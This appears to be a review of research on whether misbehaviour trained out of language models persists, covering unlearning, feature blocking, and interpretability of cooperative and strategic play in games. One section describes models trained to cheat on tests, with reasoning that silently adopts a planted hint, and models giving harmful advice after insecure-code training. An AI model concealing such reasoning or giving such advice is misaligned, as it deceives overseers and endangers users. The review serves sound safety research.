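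Restoring a model's performance on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred good answers, far more than for coding or mathematics. The researchers suggest that a single letter contains less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. The same problem would affect the betrayal game, where the whole answer is "action1" or "action2". A model might need many examples to play as it did before, even if it had lost none of its strategic reasoning.

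Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. They then retrained the unlearned models on 628 questions about some of the unlearned facts and tested them on others. For facts from pretraining, such as the years of historical events, the models recovered at least 88% of the original model's accuracy, so unlearning had left most of that knowledge in place.

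The result was different for facts that Deeb and Roger had added themselves. They fine-tuned the model on the birth years of invented people, then made it unlearn them. With two of the three methods, recovery stayed below 35%, and since this measure counts lucky guesses, the model may have retained almost none of the facts. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, experiments that add a behaviour through fine-tuning and then remove it will make removal look easier than it is for anything learned in pretraining.

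They also tested a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught the birth years to the first half of the model's layers, froze those layers and trained only the second half to hide some of the years. Accuracy on the hidden years fell to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%.

### Two models trained to misbehave

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained two kinds of misbehaviour into language models, trained the misbehaviour out again with several methods, and measured how much of it came back.

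The first model cheats on multiple-choice tests. It was trained on 2,000 questions, 80% of which came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had chosen E or a piece of fake grading code. In the training answers, the reasoning mentions the hint halfway through, adopts the suggested answer and then continues as if working normally. The researchers take the questions that the model gets right without a hint and measure how often adding one switches its answer to the suggested one. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, was already fairly easy to mislead, switching on 26.1% of these questions before training. Training raised this to 70.3%.

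The second model was trained on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code. It then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, it suggested expired medications to a user who said they were bored. To measure this, He and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of eight open questions and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score them from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values. They counted scores below 30 as misaligned, which included 29.5% of the insecure-code model's answers.

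To suppress the cheating, they used 1,000 new questions with hints, each paired with honest reasoning and the right answer. The insecure-code model had no trigger that they could target, so they used 500 general safety prompts with answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They compared several ways of training on this material:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to reproduce the good answers.
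- **GRPO** rewards the model's own good answers and penalises its bad ones.
- **Gradient ascent** reverses the usual update, so that the bad training examples become less probable, and also trains on some normal ones.
- **Prefix-SFT** starts with part of a bad answer and trains the model on a fixed correction followed by a good answer.
- **PEARL**, their own method, also starts from partial bad answers, but the model has to find its own way back and gets a reward for doing so.

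In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that mostly behaves well gets little practice at recovering from a bad start, because its own attempts rarely go wrong. To provide that practice in PEARL, He and colleagues saved bad answers from the misbehaving model, cut them off at random points and had the new model continue them. The reward depended only on the continuation.

### How much cheating came back

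He and colleagues then trained the suppressed models further in two ways. One used the data that had created the misbehaviour, as an attacker might. The other used 6,000 worked solutions to maths and coding problems, as a company might if it only wanted better reasoning. The table shows the cheating rate for GPT-OSS-20B.

| Method | After suppression | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
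|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Supervised fine-tuning** | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| **Prefix-SFT** | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | not reported |
| **GRPO** | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| **PEARL** | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

All four methods greatly reduced cheating, but in every case much of it returned after further training on 2,000 examples. The experiment has no control for this training, such as the original model trained on the same examples. It therefore shows which method's effect lasts longest, but not whether the suppressed models had kept anything that made cheating easier to relearn.

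The unrelated examples can't teach a model to follow hints, so the increases in the last column are better evidence that something had survived, though it may be the original model's tendency to treat hints as reliable rather than the planted cheating. The increases are also small. The test had 200 questions, and the model got a little over half right without a hint, so the rise from 5.9% to 11.1% amounts to about five questions.

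PEARL's advantage did not hold on Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, where it matched supervised fine-tuning after 500 cheating examples but was less durable after 2,000. Gradient ascent failed in both models. It left GPT-OSS-20B cheating 44.7% of the time. On Qwen3-4B, it cut the rate to 0.6%, but the model was then too damaged to cheat effectively, getting only 0.7% of the questions with hints right.

He et al. also checked whether the suppressed models still reasoned towards the planted answer before giving the right one. On 30 questions with hints, when the cheating model's final answer was correct, its reasoning had been heading for the planted answer 33% of the time. After suppression, this fell to at most 7% with every method. The test covers only written reasoning and a small sample, but it is some evidence that suppression changed more than the final answer.

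### How much harmful advice came back

Results from He and colleagues let us compare the insecure-code model with a model that had never misbehaved. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after further training on insecure code. In this comparison, GRPO and PEARL followed a short round of supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | No retraining | 2,000 examples | 6,000 examples | 18,000 examples |
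|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original, apparently untouched** | 1.45% | 13.31% | 19.11% | 26.52% |
| **Supervised fine-tuning** | 3.83% | 7.21% | 10.48% | 14.82% |
| **Prefix-SFT** | 1.56% | 5.12% | 8.86% | 12.54% |
| **GRPO** | 3.15% | 4.30% | 5.52% | 6.28% |
| **PEARL** | 1.02% | 1.15% | 1.42% | 1.67% |

He et al. label the first row "Base" and do not call it a control, but its starting scores match those of the original model. After 2,000 examples, this model was already giving more misaligned answers than any of the four suppressed models. If suppression had only hidden the misalignment, retraining should have brought it back faster than it arose in the original model. This test therefore shows no sign that the misalignment remained in the suppressed models.

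This result doesn't establish what the suppressed models had kept from the insecure-code training, because they had also been trained on 500 safety prompts and the original model had not. That safety training may have made them slower to learn harmful behaviour. The right control would be an original model given the same safety training, but no insecure code, before the same retraining. If it resisted as well as the suppressed models did, the table would not be evidence of what they had kept.

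PEARL's result is still impressive as protection. GPT-4o-mini was used for both the training reward and the evaluation, so the model might have learned to score well with that particular judge, but three other judge models also rated under 1.5% of its answers misaligned at every stage. PEARL also generated more answers per prompt than GRPO in the main comparison, but when He and colleagues gave both methods 24 answers per prompt, the misalignment rates after 18,000 examples were 0.12% for PEARL and 1.50% for GRPO. Prefix-SFT starts from the same partial bad answers as PEARL and was far less durable, so the benefit seems to come from having the model work out its own recovery.

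Further training on the unrelated mathematics and coding solutions did not bring the harmful answers back. After supervised fine-tuning, it reduced the rate of harmful answers from 3.62% to 0.88%.

### Blocking features during training

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, try to prevent emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of wrong financial advice. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 40% of unrelated test prompts, compared with 0% for the original model.

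They looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They picked out the features that had changed most between the original and the misaligned model, then strengthened or weakened each one while the models were answering. They kept 20 features that could make the original model misbehave and make the misaligned model behave better.

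They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on these features. Let z be a feature's activation in the model during training and z₀ its activation in a frozen copy of the original. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is λ · max(0, z − z₀)². If z₀ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.09λ when training raises z to 0.8 and zero when z falls to 0.3. For a feature that falls with misalignment, the penalty is λ · max(0, z₀ − z)².

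With λ at 1,000, misalignment fell from 40% to 21% with almost no loss of quality. With λ at 100,000, it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent. Across six kinds of training data, including bad legal and bad career advice, an intermediate setting reduced misalignment in other subjects by 93% on average. The models still gave bad advice in the subject they had trained on, as intended.

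When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned when they froze every layer after the one they were monitoring, so changes to later layers weren't needed. When they replaced the monitored layer's activations with the original model's during text generation, the misalignment disappeared. They searched again and found other features in the same layer that could produce it. Training had apparently produced the same behaviour in another way, through changes at or before that layer. Blocking both the old and new features kept misalignment lower but did not rule out other ways for it to return.

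*BLOCK-EM* shows that a behaviour can appear without the features that first produced it, though it does not test relearning, because its training pushes the model towards bad advice throughout. So if selfish play returned in a morally trained model, that would not prove that the old calculation had survived. A fast return would suggest that the model had kept something useful, which could be the calculation itself or parts from which training can quickly build another.

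### Models that never learned the behaviour

Filtering the pretraining data to stop a model from learning an ability may only delay the learning. In Jain and colleagues' story experiment, the control model, which had seen no plot twists in pretraining, learned them more slowly than the fine-tuned models but had caught up after 3,000 steps of retraining.

Another approach is distillation, in which a fresh network learns to imitate an existing model's answers. If a suppressed ability never affects those answers, the fresh network has nothing to learn it from. Distillation works less well for removing strategic reasoning, because moral answers can depend on it. If a model cooperates only with cooperators, its answers depend on what others do, and a network that imitates it well has to learn to track that too. Distillation would therefore remove only the parts of strategic reasoning that don't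 affect the model's answers.

### What carries over to strategic reasoning

The cheating and harmful advice in these experiments are dispositions more than abilities. A model needs very little skill to follow a hint, and GPT-OSS-20B could read the hints before, during and after suppression, so the return of cheating reflected a change in its inclination. Likewise, if a morally trained model quickly goes back to betraying its partners, this shows that its cooperation was fragile, but not how well it can work out when betrayal is the best move. A test of strategic reasoning has to vary the payoffs and partners during retraining and score the model on whether it finds the best move.

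Language models learn most of their strategic reasoning in pretraining. In that respect, it is more like the historical dates, which Deeb and Roger found hard to remove, than the invented birth years. It is therefore more likely to survive fine-tuning than the experiments on planted behaviour suggest. But Deeb and Roger's test does not cover general skills such as coding, so a study of strategic reasoning would still need a control.

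Testing the parts of strategic reasoning separately would partly solve this problem. Researchers could retrain a model only on finding the best reply in a payoff table, then test whether it also improves at predicting an opponent or planning for the last round. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, unlocking one skill often unlocked another. If the other parts improve much more than in the control, moral training had probably suppressed them all with one general habit. If they don't, the result is harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger warn that each fact could be hidden in a separate place in a model, so that recovering some would not reveal the rest. The same could be true of the parts of a skill.

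None of the experiments on morally trained game players described above includes a relearning test. Tennant and colleagues came closest by training models first on selfish rewards and then on moral ones, but they did not retrain the models on selfish rewards afterward. Even if they had, a fast return to "action2" would have been weak evidence that strategic reasoning had survived, because a model can relearn to print that word without comparing payoffs.

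## What happens inside a model that cooperates when defection pays more?

In Llama-3-8B, most layers favour "Defect" in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The late layers then swing almost completely to "Cooperate", and the last layer swings back to a slight preference for "Defect". Although the late swing looks like suppression of a strategic answer, it is poor evidence that fine-tuning hides an ability to find the best move. The swing depends on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", and it is even stronger in a version of the model that has had only pretraining.

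### Four models play the named game

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four open models play 50 rounds against copies of themselves. Two were Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two were Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. The prompt included the name of the game, its equilibrium ("Nash: both defect"), and an instruction for each model to maximise its own total over many rounds.

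They scored play by its distance from the Nash equilibrium of a single round. Each player's record is a pair of numbers, the shares of rounds in which it cooperated and defected. In this game, if both players always defect, both have (0, 1), which is the equilibrium, so the distance is 0. If both always cooperate, both have (1, 0), so each of the four numbers differs from equilibrium by 1 and the distance is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2.

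| Instruction | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer in one word** | 0.04 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| **Think step by step first** | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| **May reason privately first** | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 1.34 |

When the models gave one-word answers, the three larger ones cooperated in every round of every run, while the small one defected in almost every round. When the larger models reasoned step by step, they defected in most or all rounds, though the Qwen models' results varied widely between runs.

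Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the larger models' cooperation a complete failure to play Nash. That is true of a single round, but mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium outcome when a game is likely enough to continue, and the prompt doesn't specify when this one ends. Over 50 rounds, two players who always cooperate earn 150 points each, while two who always defect earn 50 each. The distance measure doesn't account for repetition because it compares all play with the single-round equilibrium.

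The larger models also stopped cooperating when their partner did not cooperate. When paired with Llama-3-8B, they ended at distances of 0.07 to 0.09, which means the larger model could have cooperated in at most about three of the 50 rounds. This may reflect reasoning that defection is the best reply to a defector, or simply copying of the partner's last move.

### Reading the layers one at a time

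Normally, only the last layer's residual stream goes through the matrix that produces token scores. The logit lens applies that matrix to the residual stream after an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos kept only the probabilities of "Cooperate" and "Defect" and rescaled them to add up to 1. If a layer gives "Cooperate" 2%, "Defect" 3% and other words the remaining 95%, the rescaled probability of "Cooperate" is 0.4.

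They applied the lens to 50 prompts, each with a made-up history of 5 to 24 rounds in which both players always defected. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, the average readout favoured "Defect" through layer 23. The readout for "Cooperate" then rose to 0.952 at layer 30 and fell to 0.393 at the output. In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, it reached 0.970 at layer 77 and ended at 0.821. In Qwen2.5-72B, it fell as low as 0.131 in the middle layers, jumped to 0.970 at layer 77 and ended at 0.589.

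Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the rise a cooperative override and the fall after it a correction. On their account, all three models compute the override, but their last layers undo it to different degrees.

The early layers' preference for "Defect" may not come from strategic calculation. "Defect" is the best move in a single round, but it is also the word repeated in the made-up history, where both players always defected. A model that favoured repeated words would give the same readout in the early layers as one that compared payoffs. A history of mutual cooperation would separate the two explanations, because the repeated word would then be "Cooperate" while the best single-round move would still be "Defect".

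When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let Llama-3-8B continue these prompts, it wrote "Please respond with your answer" rather than either word. The prompts lacked the chat format that the models had when they played, and they asked for reasoning before the answer. The readout gives the correct ratio between the two words, but at a point where the model would have written a different word.

### Does the readout match how the models play?

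Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report that the three models rank in the same order by their final readouts as by their play with step-by-step reasoning, but the paper's figures contradict this.

| Model | Final readout for "Cooperate" | Distance from equilibrium with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | 0.393 | 0.04 |
| **Qwen2.5-72B** | 0.589 | 0.29 |
| **Llama-3-70B** | 0.821 | 0.00 |

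The paper calls Llama-3-70B's distance of 0.00 "full cooperation", but on its scale 0 is equilibrium play and 2 is full cooperation. Elsewhere, it describes the same result as near-Nash. Llama-3-70B therefore had the most cooperative readout but defected most. The rank correlation between readout and cooperation is −0.5, where 1 would mean the two orders matched perfectly.

The readouts fit the results of the one-word games better, since Llama-3-8B has the lowest readout and is the only one of the three models that defected in those games. But the lens prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, so they weren't designed for comparison with one-word games. Three models are also too few for a ranking to mean much, since a random order would match one time in six.

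### Which parts carry the swing?

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos trained a linear probe to tell from Llama-3-8B's activations whether the opponent in the history had always defected or always cooperated. The probe was right every time, at every layer. This is an easy test because each history repeats a single word for the opponent's moves, so the result doesn't show that the model can follow an opponent who changes strategy. They couldn't train a similar probe for the model's own choice because the model favoured "Defect" on all 100 prompts, which left no examples of the other choice.

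Lekeas and Stamatopoulos ablated the five attention heads that attended most to the opponent's past moves, setting their outputs to zero to see whether the readout changed. Ablating any one of these heads changed it by at most 0.072, and ablating all five together changed it by 0.041. Ablating all 32 heads in layer 10 changed it by 0.220, so the method worked.

They conclude that many components share the override. The test supports only the narrower claim that these five of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads do not carry it. A head could also produce the swing by attending to the action names in the instructions, and a search for heads that attend to past moves would probably miss it. Small groups of heads can have large effects in other tasks. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that changing only three heads controls a model's persona and style.

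### One direction that changes the readout

Steering adds a chosen direction to the residual stream while the model runs. Researchers usually find this direction by recording activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, averaging the activations for each set and subtracting one average from the other. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos extracted such a direction at layer 22 of Llama-3-8B. They scaled it to length 1, multiplied it by a strength and added it at layers 20, 22 and 24, at every token of the prompt.

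At a strength of −5, the readout for "Cooperate" fell from 0.393 to 0.005. It rose to 0.821 at +10 and 0.974 at +15. The model's text was still fluent at −5, but it was visibly worse at +10 and collapsed into repetition at ±20.

Clamping is more precise because it sets how far the residual stream extends along the direction, whatever the value was before. If h is the residual stream and v is the direction, the clamped version is

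h − (h · v)v + cv.

The second term removes h's existing component along v, and the third adds the chosen value c in its place. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did this at one layer and one token. As they raised c from −30 to +30 in twenty steps, the readout for "Cooperate" rose at every step, from 0.000 to 0.925, and the text stayed fluent. This is the strongest causal result in the paper, but it is limited to the two-word readout, because even at +30 the model continued with "Please make a decision, and we" rather than with a move.

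Extracting the direction again from three fresh sets of prompts gave new directions that were close to one another but nearly at right angles to the original. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. It was at least 0.978 between the new directions, and at most 0.016 in absolute value between each of them and the original. The residual stream in this model has 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in absolute value. The original is therefore about as close to the new directions as a random vector would be.

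The next table shows what happened to the readout for "Cooperate" when they clamped each direction.

| Direction | At c = −30 | At c = +30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 0.000 | 0.925 |
| **Fresh, first set** | 0.048 | 0.081 |
| **Fresh, second set** | 0.020 | 0.506 |
| **Fresh, third set** | 0.034 | 0.206 |
| **Random, first** | 0.786 | 0.111 |
| **Random, second** | 0.039 | 0.064 |
| **Random, third** | 0.858 | 0.038 |

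Clamping two of the three random directions moved the readout by 0.675 and 0.820, not far short of the original direction's 0.925. This undercuts Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's argument that clamping singles out the original direction because random ones hardly work. The two random directions moved the readout the opposite way, but the sign of a random direction is arbitrary. A large swing at these settings is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a direction to decide. Values of ±30 may lie far outside the range the model produces on its own, and many directions could disturb the answer there.

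"Cooperation" seems too broad a name for the original direction. In Stag Hunt, adding it favoured the hare, which is the safe move, over the stag, which is the cooperative one. In Battle of the Sexes, another name for Bach or Stravinsky, it had no steady effect within the range where the text stays readable. It also gave no reliable control in Matching Pennies, where one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match.

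### Circle and Square

To find out what triggers the cooperation, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed the prompt in stages. They removed the sentence stating the equilibrium, then replaced the description of the Prisoner's Dilemma with one of a neutral two-player task. Next, they doubled every payoff and added 1, which leaves the best moves unchanged. Finally, they renamed the actions Circle and Square. The table shows how often the first player cooperated.

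| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Named game** | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Equilibrium not stated** | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| **Neutral description** | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **New payoffs** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| **Circle and Square** | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The larger models nearly always cooperated when the action was called "Cooperate", but did so much less often when it was labelled with a shape. If they had cooperated because they calculated that it would benefit them over many rounds, the change of label should have made no difference. Their cooperation under the original label therefore looks more like a response to the word than strategic reasoning towards a different goal.

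Llama-3-8B's defection doesn't look like strategic reasoning either. The model apparently defected in response to the name of a famous game, not because it had worked out the Nash equilibrium. On the original payoffs, its cooperation rose from 2% to 51% when the description of the game became neutral, and to 100% when it also always chose its most probable answer instead of sampling.

The logit lens did not show this change. In all four versions with "Cooperate" and "Defect", Llama-3-8B's readout peaked between 0.932 and 0.952 and ended between 0.359 and 0.393, even though the model almost never cooperated in some versions and always did in others. This may be because the lens prompts contained a history of mutual defection, while the real games started without one. The similarity is still a good reason not to infer a model's play from the shape of its curve.

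When the actions were named Circle and Square, the late swing disappeared. The readout for the cooperative action peaked at 0.993 in layer 8 and then fell steadily to 0.150. In six randomly generated games, the curve peaked early and then declined when the prompt listed Circle first, but rose late when it listed Square first. Both kinds of prompt ended with a readout of 0.85 to 0.93 for whichever action the history repeated. So with neutral names, the model mostly favoured the repeated word, as the repetition explanation for the early layers predicts.

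### Suppressed competence or missing competence?

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that a word-triggered circuit, "rather than missing competence", keeps the models from Nash play. If so, the models should play well without the trigger. To test this, the researchers generated 48 two-player games with random payoffs and two actions, named Circle and Square.

| Model | Games within 0.1 of an equilibrium | Cooperation in the six social dilemmas |
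|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-72B** | 42% | 0–1% |
| **Qwen2.5-32B** | 17% | 4–11% |
| **Llama-3-8B** | 8% | 0–95% |
| **Llama-3-70B** | 0% | 7–39% |

The limit of 0.1 is strict. When each player should always pick one action, their distance from equilibrium is twice the share of rounds in which each picks the other one, so both have to pick the right action at least 95% of the time. Picking it 90% of the time gives a distance of 0.2. In 12 of the 48 games, the only equilibrium is to mix the two actions at random in certain proportions, which is harder than picking the better one. All 20 of Qwen2.5-72B's successes came from the other 36 games, where its success rate was 56%.

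Even with these allowances, the results don't show that the models had a competence hidden by the words. Llama-3-70B didn't come near equilibrium in any of the games, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos themselves write that the models show no general equilibrium competence. Their conclusion therefore has little support for three of the four models. A word can make a model always cooperate in the named game even if the model couldn't find the equilibrium with that word removed.

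Qwen2.5-72B is the exception. It cooperated in every round of the named game but in hardly any round of the six neutral dilemmas, where defection is always the better move in a single round. Apparently it can often find that move but doesn't make it when the alternative is called "Cooperate". These figures seem to cover only the first player, though. In one dilemma, the distance from equilibrium was 0.45, which means the second player, another copy of the same model, cooperated in about a third of the rounds. The model also still cooperated 47% of the time in the renamed Prisoner's Dilemma.

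This evidence of competence also comes from a different model than the evidence about the circuit. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos steered and clamped only Llama-3-8B, the one model that defects in the named game. For Qwen2.5-72B, they have the lens curve but no intervention. Nobody has yet shown in a single model that the late swing prevents an otherwise competent player from defecting.

Fine-tuning can't have created the swing, because it also appeared when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos applied the lens to the pretrained Llama-3-8B, before instruction tuning. The readout for "Cooperate" passed 0.60 by layer 13, peaked near 0.99 at layers 27 and 28, and stayed high to the end. Instruction tuning seems to have added the fall at the last layer, which makes the model less cooperative. They produced these two curves with an older set of prompts than their other results, but the difference between the models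 is large. They suggest that the model's preference for "Cooperate" came from human writing. So if a morally trained model shows a late swing towards cooperation, researchers first have to check whether it was there before the moral training.

### What reward training changed in Tic-Tac-Toe

Tic-Tac-Toe has only 5,478 legal positions, so researchers can calculate the best moves in each and know what a good player has to work out. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used GRPO to train three small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, to choose the best move. The trained models chose a best move on 27% to 76% of the boards, depending on the version, compared with at most 8% for the untrained models with the same answer format.

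Nagar and Tan then trained linear probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, before and after the reward training. They scored each probe on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect separation). The figures are for the largest Qwen model.

| What the probe had to read | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **Whose turn it is** | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| **Stage of the game** | 1.000 | 1.000 |
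| **Strategic situation, such as a forced win or a need to block** | 0.686 | 0.684 |

The models played far better, but the strategic situation was no easier to read from their activations. The stage of the game stood out much more than before. A measure of how cleanly groups of boards separate in the middle layers rose from 274 to 2,330 for the stage of the game, but only from 82 to 194 for the strategic situation. Nagar and Tan conclude that the models improved by relying more on what the prompt already states, without forming new strategic concepts.

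Other results fit this view. The best model's score dropped from 73% to 44% when the prompt drew the board in characters instead of describing it in words. On boards that are rotations or reflections of each other, it chose matching moves only a little over half the time.

The conclusion may still be too strong. On boards with at least five legal moves, the best model picked an optimal one 63.6% of the time, compared with 39.2% for random play, so it must have some way to tell good moves from bad ones. The probes covered only 11 of the model's 28 layers, and they read the activations before it had written any reasoning, so they would not detect a calculation that takes place while it writes.

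Nagar and Tan also tested which activations affect the move. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. They took pairs of boards with different best moves, ran the model on one board, and copied in the residual stream from the other at the point where the model gives its answer. At layer 25, this produced the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs. The model gave that move in 10 pairs without patching and in 12 with activations from an unrelated board. The same patch had no effect at layers 13, 17 and 21, so patching did not change the move in the middle layers, where training had rearranged the information most.

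A probe can find information that a model doesn't use. In the Tic-Tac-Toe models, a probe perfectly distinguished legal boards from boards that can't occur in a real game, yet the models played on the impossible boards as usual. Another probe, for strategic situations, scored nearly the same when the models were very poor players as it did after they became fairly good ones. So if a probe reads the payoffs equally well before and after moral fine-tuning, that doesn't show that the model still compares them.

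### Steering generosity

Other researchers have steered models towards generosity rather than towards a particular word. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, followed a method from Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, which represents character traits such as sycophancy as directions in a model's activations. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer 50 moral dilemmas under instructions to be altruistic or self-interested, and used the average difference between the two sets of activations as a direction. They then added this direction to the model's activations at layer 20 while it played new games.

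In the Dictator Game, one player divides $100 and the other has no say. The model gave away $15 on average without steering and $55 with a steering strength of 3. Steering in the opposite direction had little effect, and beyond a strength of −2 it made the model give more.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos attribute this asymmetry to the override they describe. They argue that a push towards cooperation amplifies a process that is already active, while a push away can only dampen it. Sun and Zhang think that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions. Part of the asymmetry also has a simpler explanation, since a player who gives $15 can give $85 more but only $15 less. This limit doesn't explain why strong negative steering increased the gifts. Sun and Zhang found that the model's answers became less coherent at high steering strengths in either direction.

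Steering can also change a model's words more than its choices. In a game where the model had caused another player to lose $100 and could now pay compensation, the strongest steering tripled the altruism score that a second model gave its answers but raised the payment by only half. In several games, steering toward forgiveness made the model write more about rebuilding trust but send less money, often around $30. Researchers who look for selfish or moral reasoning in a model's written answers could, like the second model, mistake a change in wording for a change in behavior.

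In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for smaller components. They gave Llama-3.1-8B two prompts for the Dictator Game that differed in one word, "generous" or "selfish". The model gave away 49.1% of the money when the word was "generous" and 22.1% when it was "selfish". They then used a sparse autoencoder to find 2,048 features that differed consistently between the two conditions, and sorted the more active ones by the kind of task that activated them.

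Features that were relatively more active on multi-step reasoning tasks had the largest effect. When Zhang and colleagues patched these features from the selfish run into the generous one, giving fell by 10.3 percentage points, over a third of the gap in giving between the two prompts. Patching features linked to quick judgments lowered it by 1.0 point, and patching a random set of the same size lowered it by 0.6.

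They then combined both groups of features into one steering direction and tried it in other games. In the Trust Game, the model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with positive steering and 2.8% with negative steering. Steering had almost no effect on three arithmetic puzzles, so the direction doesn't simply make the model's numbers larger.

The steering direction may represent fair division rather than altruism. Positive steering moved gifts in the Dictator Game towards an equal split and raised the lowest offer the model would accept in the Ultimatum Game. Rejecting a small offer leaves both players with less, so an altruist has no reason to do it, but someone who insists on equal shares does. The Trust Game result is ambiguous too, because a player may invest more out of greater care for the other player or because they expect to get more back.

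These effects don't require the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, Chojnacki (2025) called the two actions "green" and "blue" and tested all 64 possible histories of three rounds, with four possible outcomes per round. He steered the model with single features from sparse autoencoders and averaged the probability of defection in the fourth round over these histories.

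| Feature and model | Steering towards it | No steering | Steering away |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Sacrifice", Gemma-2B** | 22% | 55% | 69% |
| **"Good faith", Llama-3-8B** | 47% | 70% | 75% |

Steering the "good faith" feature lowered defection by about 23 percentage points compared with the unsteered model. The 28-point drop reported in Chojnacki's abstract is the difference between steering in the two opposite directions. Steering a "trust" feature, which was not active on the prompt beforehand, lowered defection only from 50% to 47%. Some features with no obvious link to the game, including one for "environment", had large effects. Chojnacki tested over 2,000 features in Gemma-2B alone, so some were likely to have large effects by chance.

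If steering a feature changes a model's move, that doesn't show that the model would have used the feature to decide without steering, or that the steered model worked out its move. When steering makes a morally trained model defect, it may have restored a calculation that training had suppressed, or it may only have made the word for that move more probable. Harding and Sharadin's test, which changes the payoffs, would help distinguish these two explanations.

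Steering may also help separate a model's own behaviour from its expectations of others. Sun and Zhang made a second direction from answers that expressed high or low expectations of other people's altruism. This direction changed the model's predictions about its partner more than the first did, so the two seem to be partly separate inside the model. In the fine-tuning experiment with GPT-4o, the moral agent predicted that others would behave much as it did. With an open model, researchers could check whether moral training had moved both directions together or only the one for the model's own behaviour.

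## What does moral training change inside the network?

Moral training seems to change how a model uses information more than what information it has, but the evidence is indirect. In Gemma-3-4B, a probe could detect whether a story sympathised with someone's actions or condemned them both before and after instruction tuning, but only the tuned model's verdict depended on this difference. In a larger Gemma model, moral rewards changed the activations far more than random rewards did, and adding a single direction to the untrained model reproduced most of the change in behaviour. Neither experiment tested whether the models could still work out which move would benefit them most.

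### Comparing two copies of one model

Matched checkpoints are saved copies of one model that differ only in a training step. They share an architecture, a vocabulary and a pretraining run, so any systematic difference between them comes from that step. In Llama-3-8B, the late swing towards "Cooperate" also appears in the pretrained copy. Without that copy for comparison, researchers could mistake the swing for an effect of training in good behaviour.

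Earlier comparisons mostly found that fine-tuning reuses what is already in the network. Jain and colleagues' letter-counting network kept its old calculation under a thin "wrapper" when the new training was gentle. Prakash and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuned versions of Llama were better than the original at tracking which object is in which box, but used the same circuit.

The clearest case of suppression comes from Lee and colleagues (2024), who trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic text by showing it pairs of preferred and rejected continuations. Training left the components that promote toxic words almost unchanged but shifted the activations slightly, so these components switched on less often. When the researchers made a few of them easier to switch on, the toxic text came back. Producing a rude word is much simpler than planning a betrayal, though, so a strategic skill may not survive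 training in the same way.

### Moral framing before and after instruction tuning

Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B in *Decoded but Unused*, a short ICML workshop paper. They took 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* and wrote sympathetic, condemning and abstract versions of each. They then asked the models whether the actions were justified and recorded the difference between the scores (logits) for "Yes" and "No".

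| | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| **Best probe accuracy, sympathetic or condemning** | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| **Average shift towards "Yes" in the sympathetic version** | 0.04 logits | 12.18 logits |
| **Dilemmas that shifted towards "Yes"** | 51% | 83% |
| **Cosine between framing and verdict, layer 25** | 0.04 | 0.31 |

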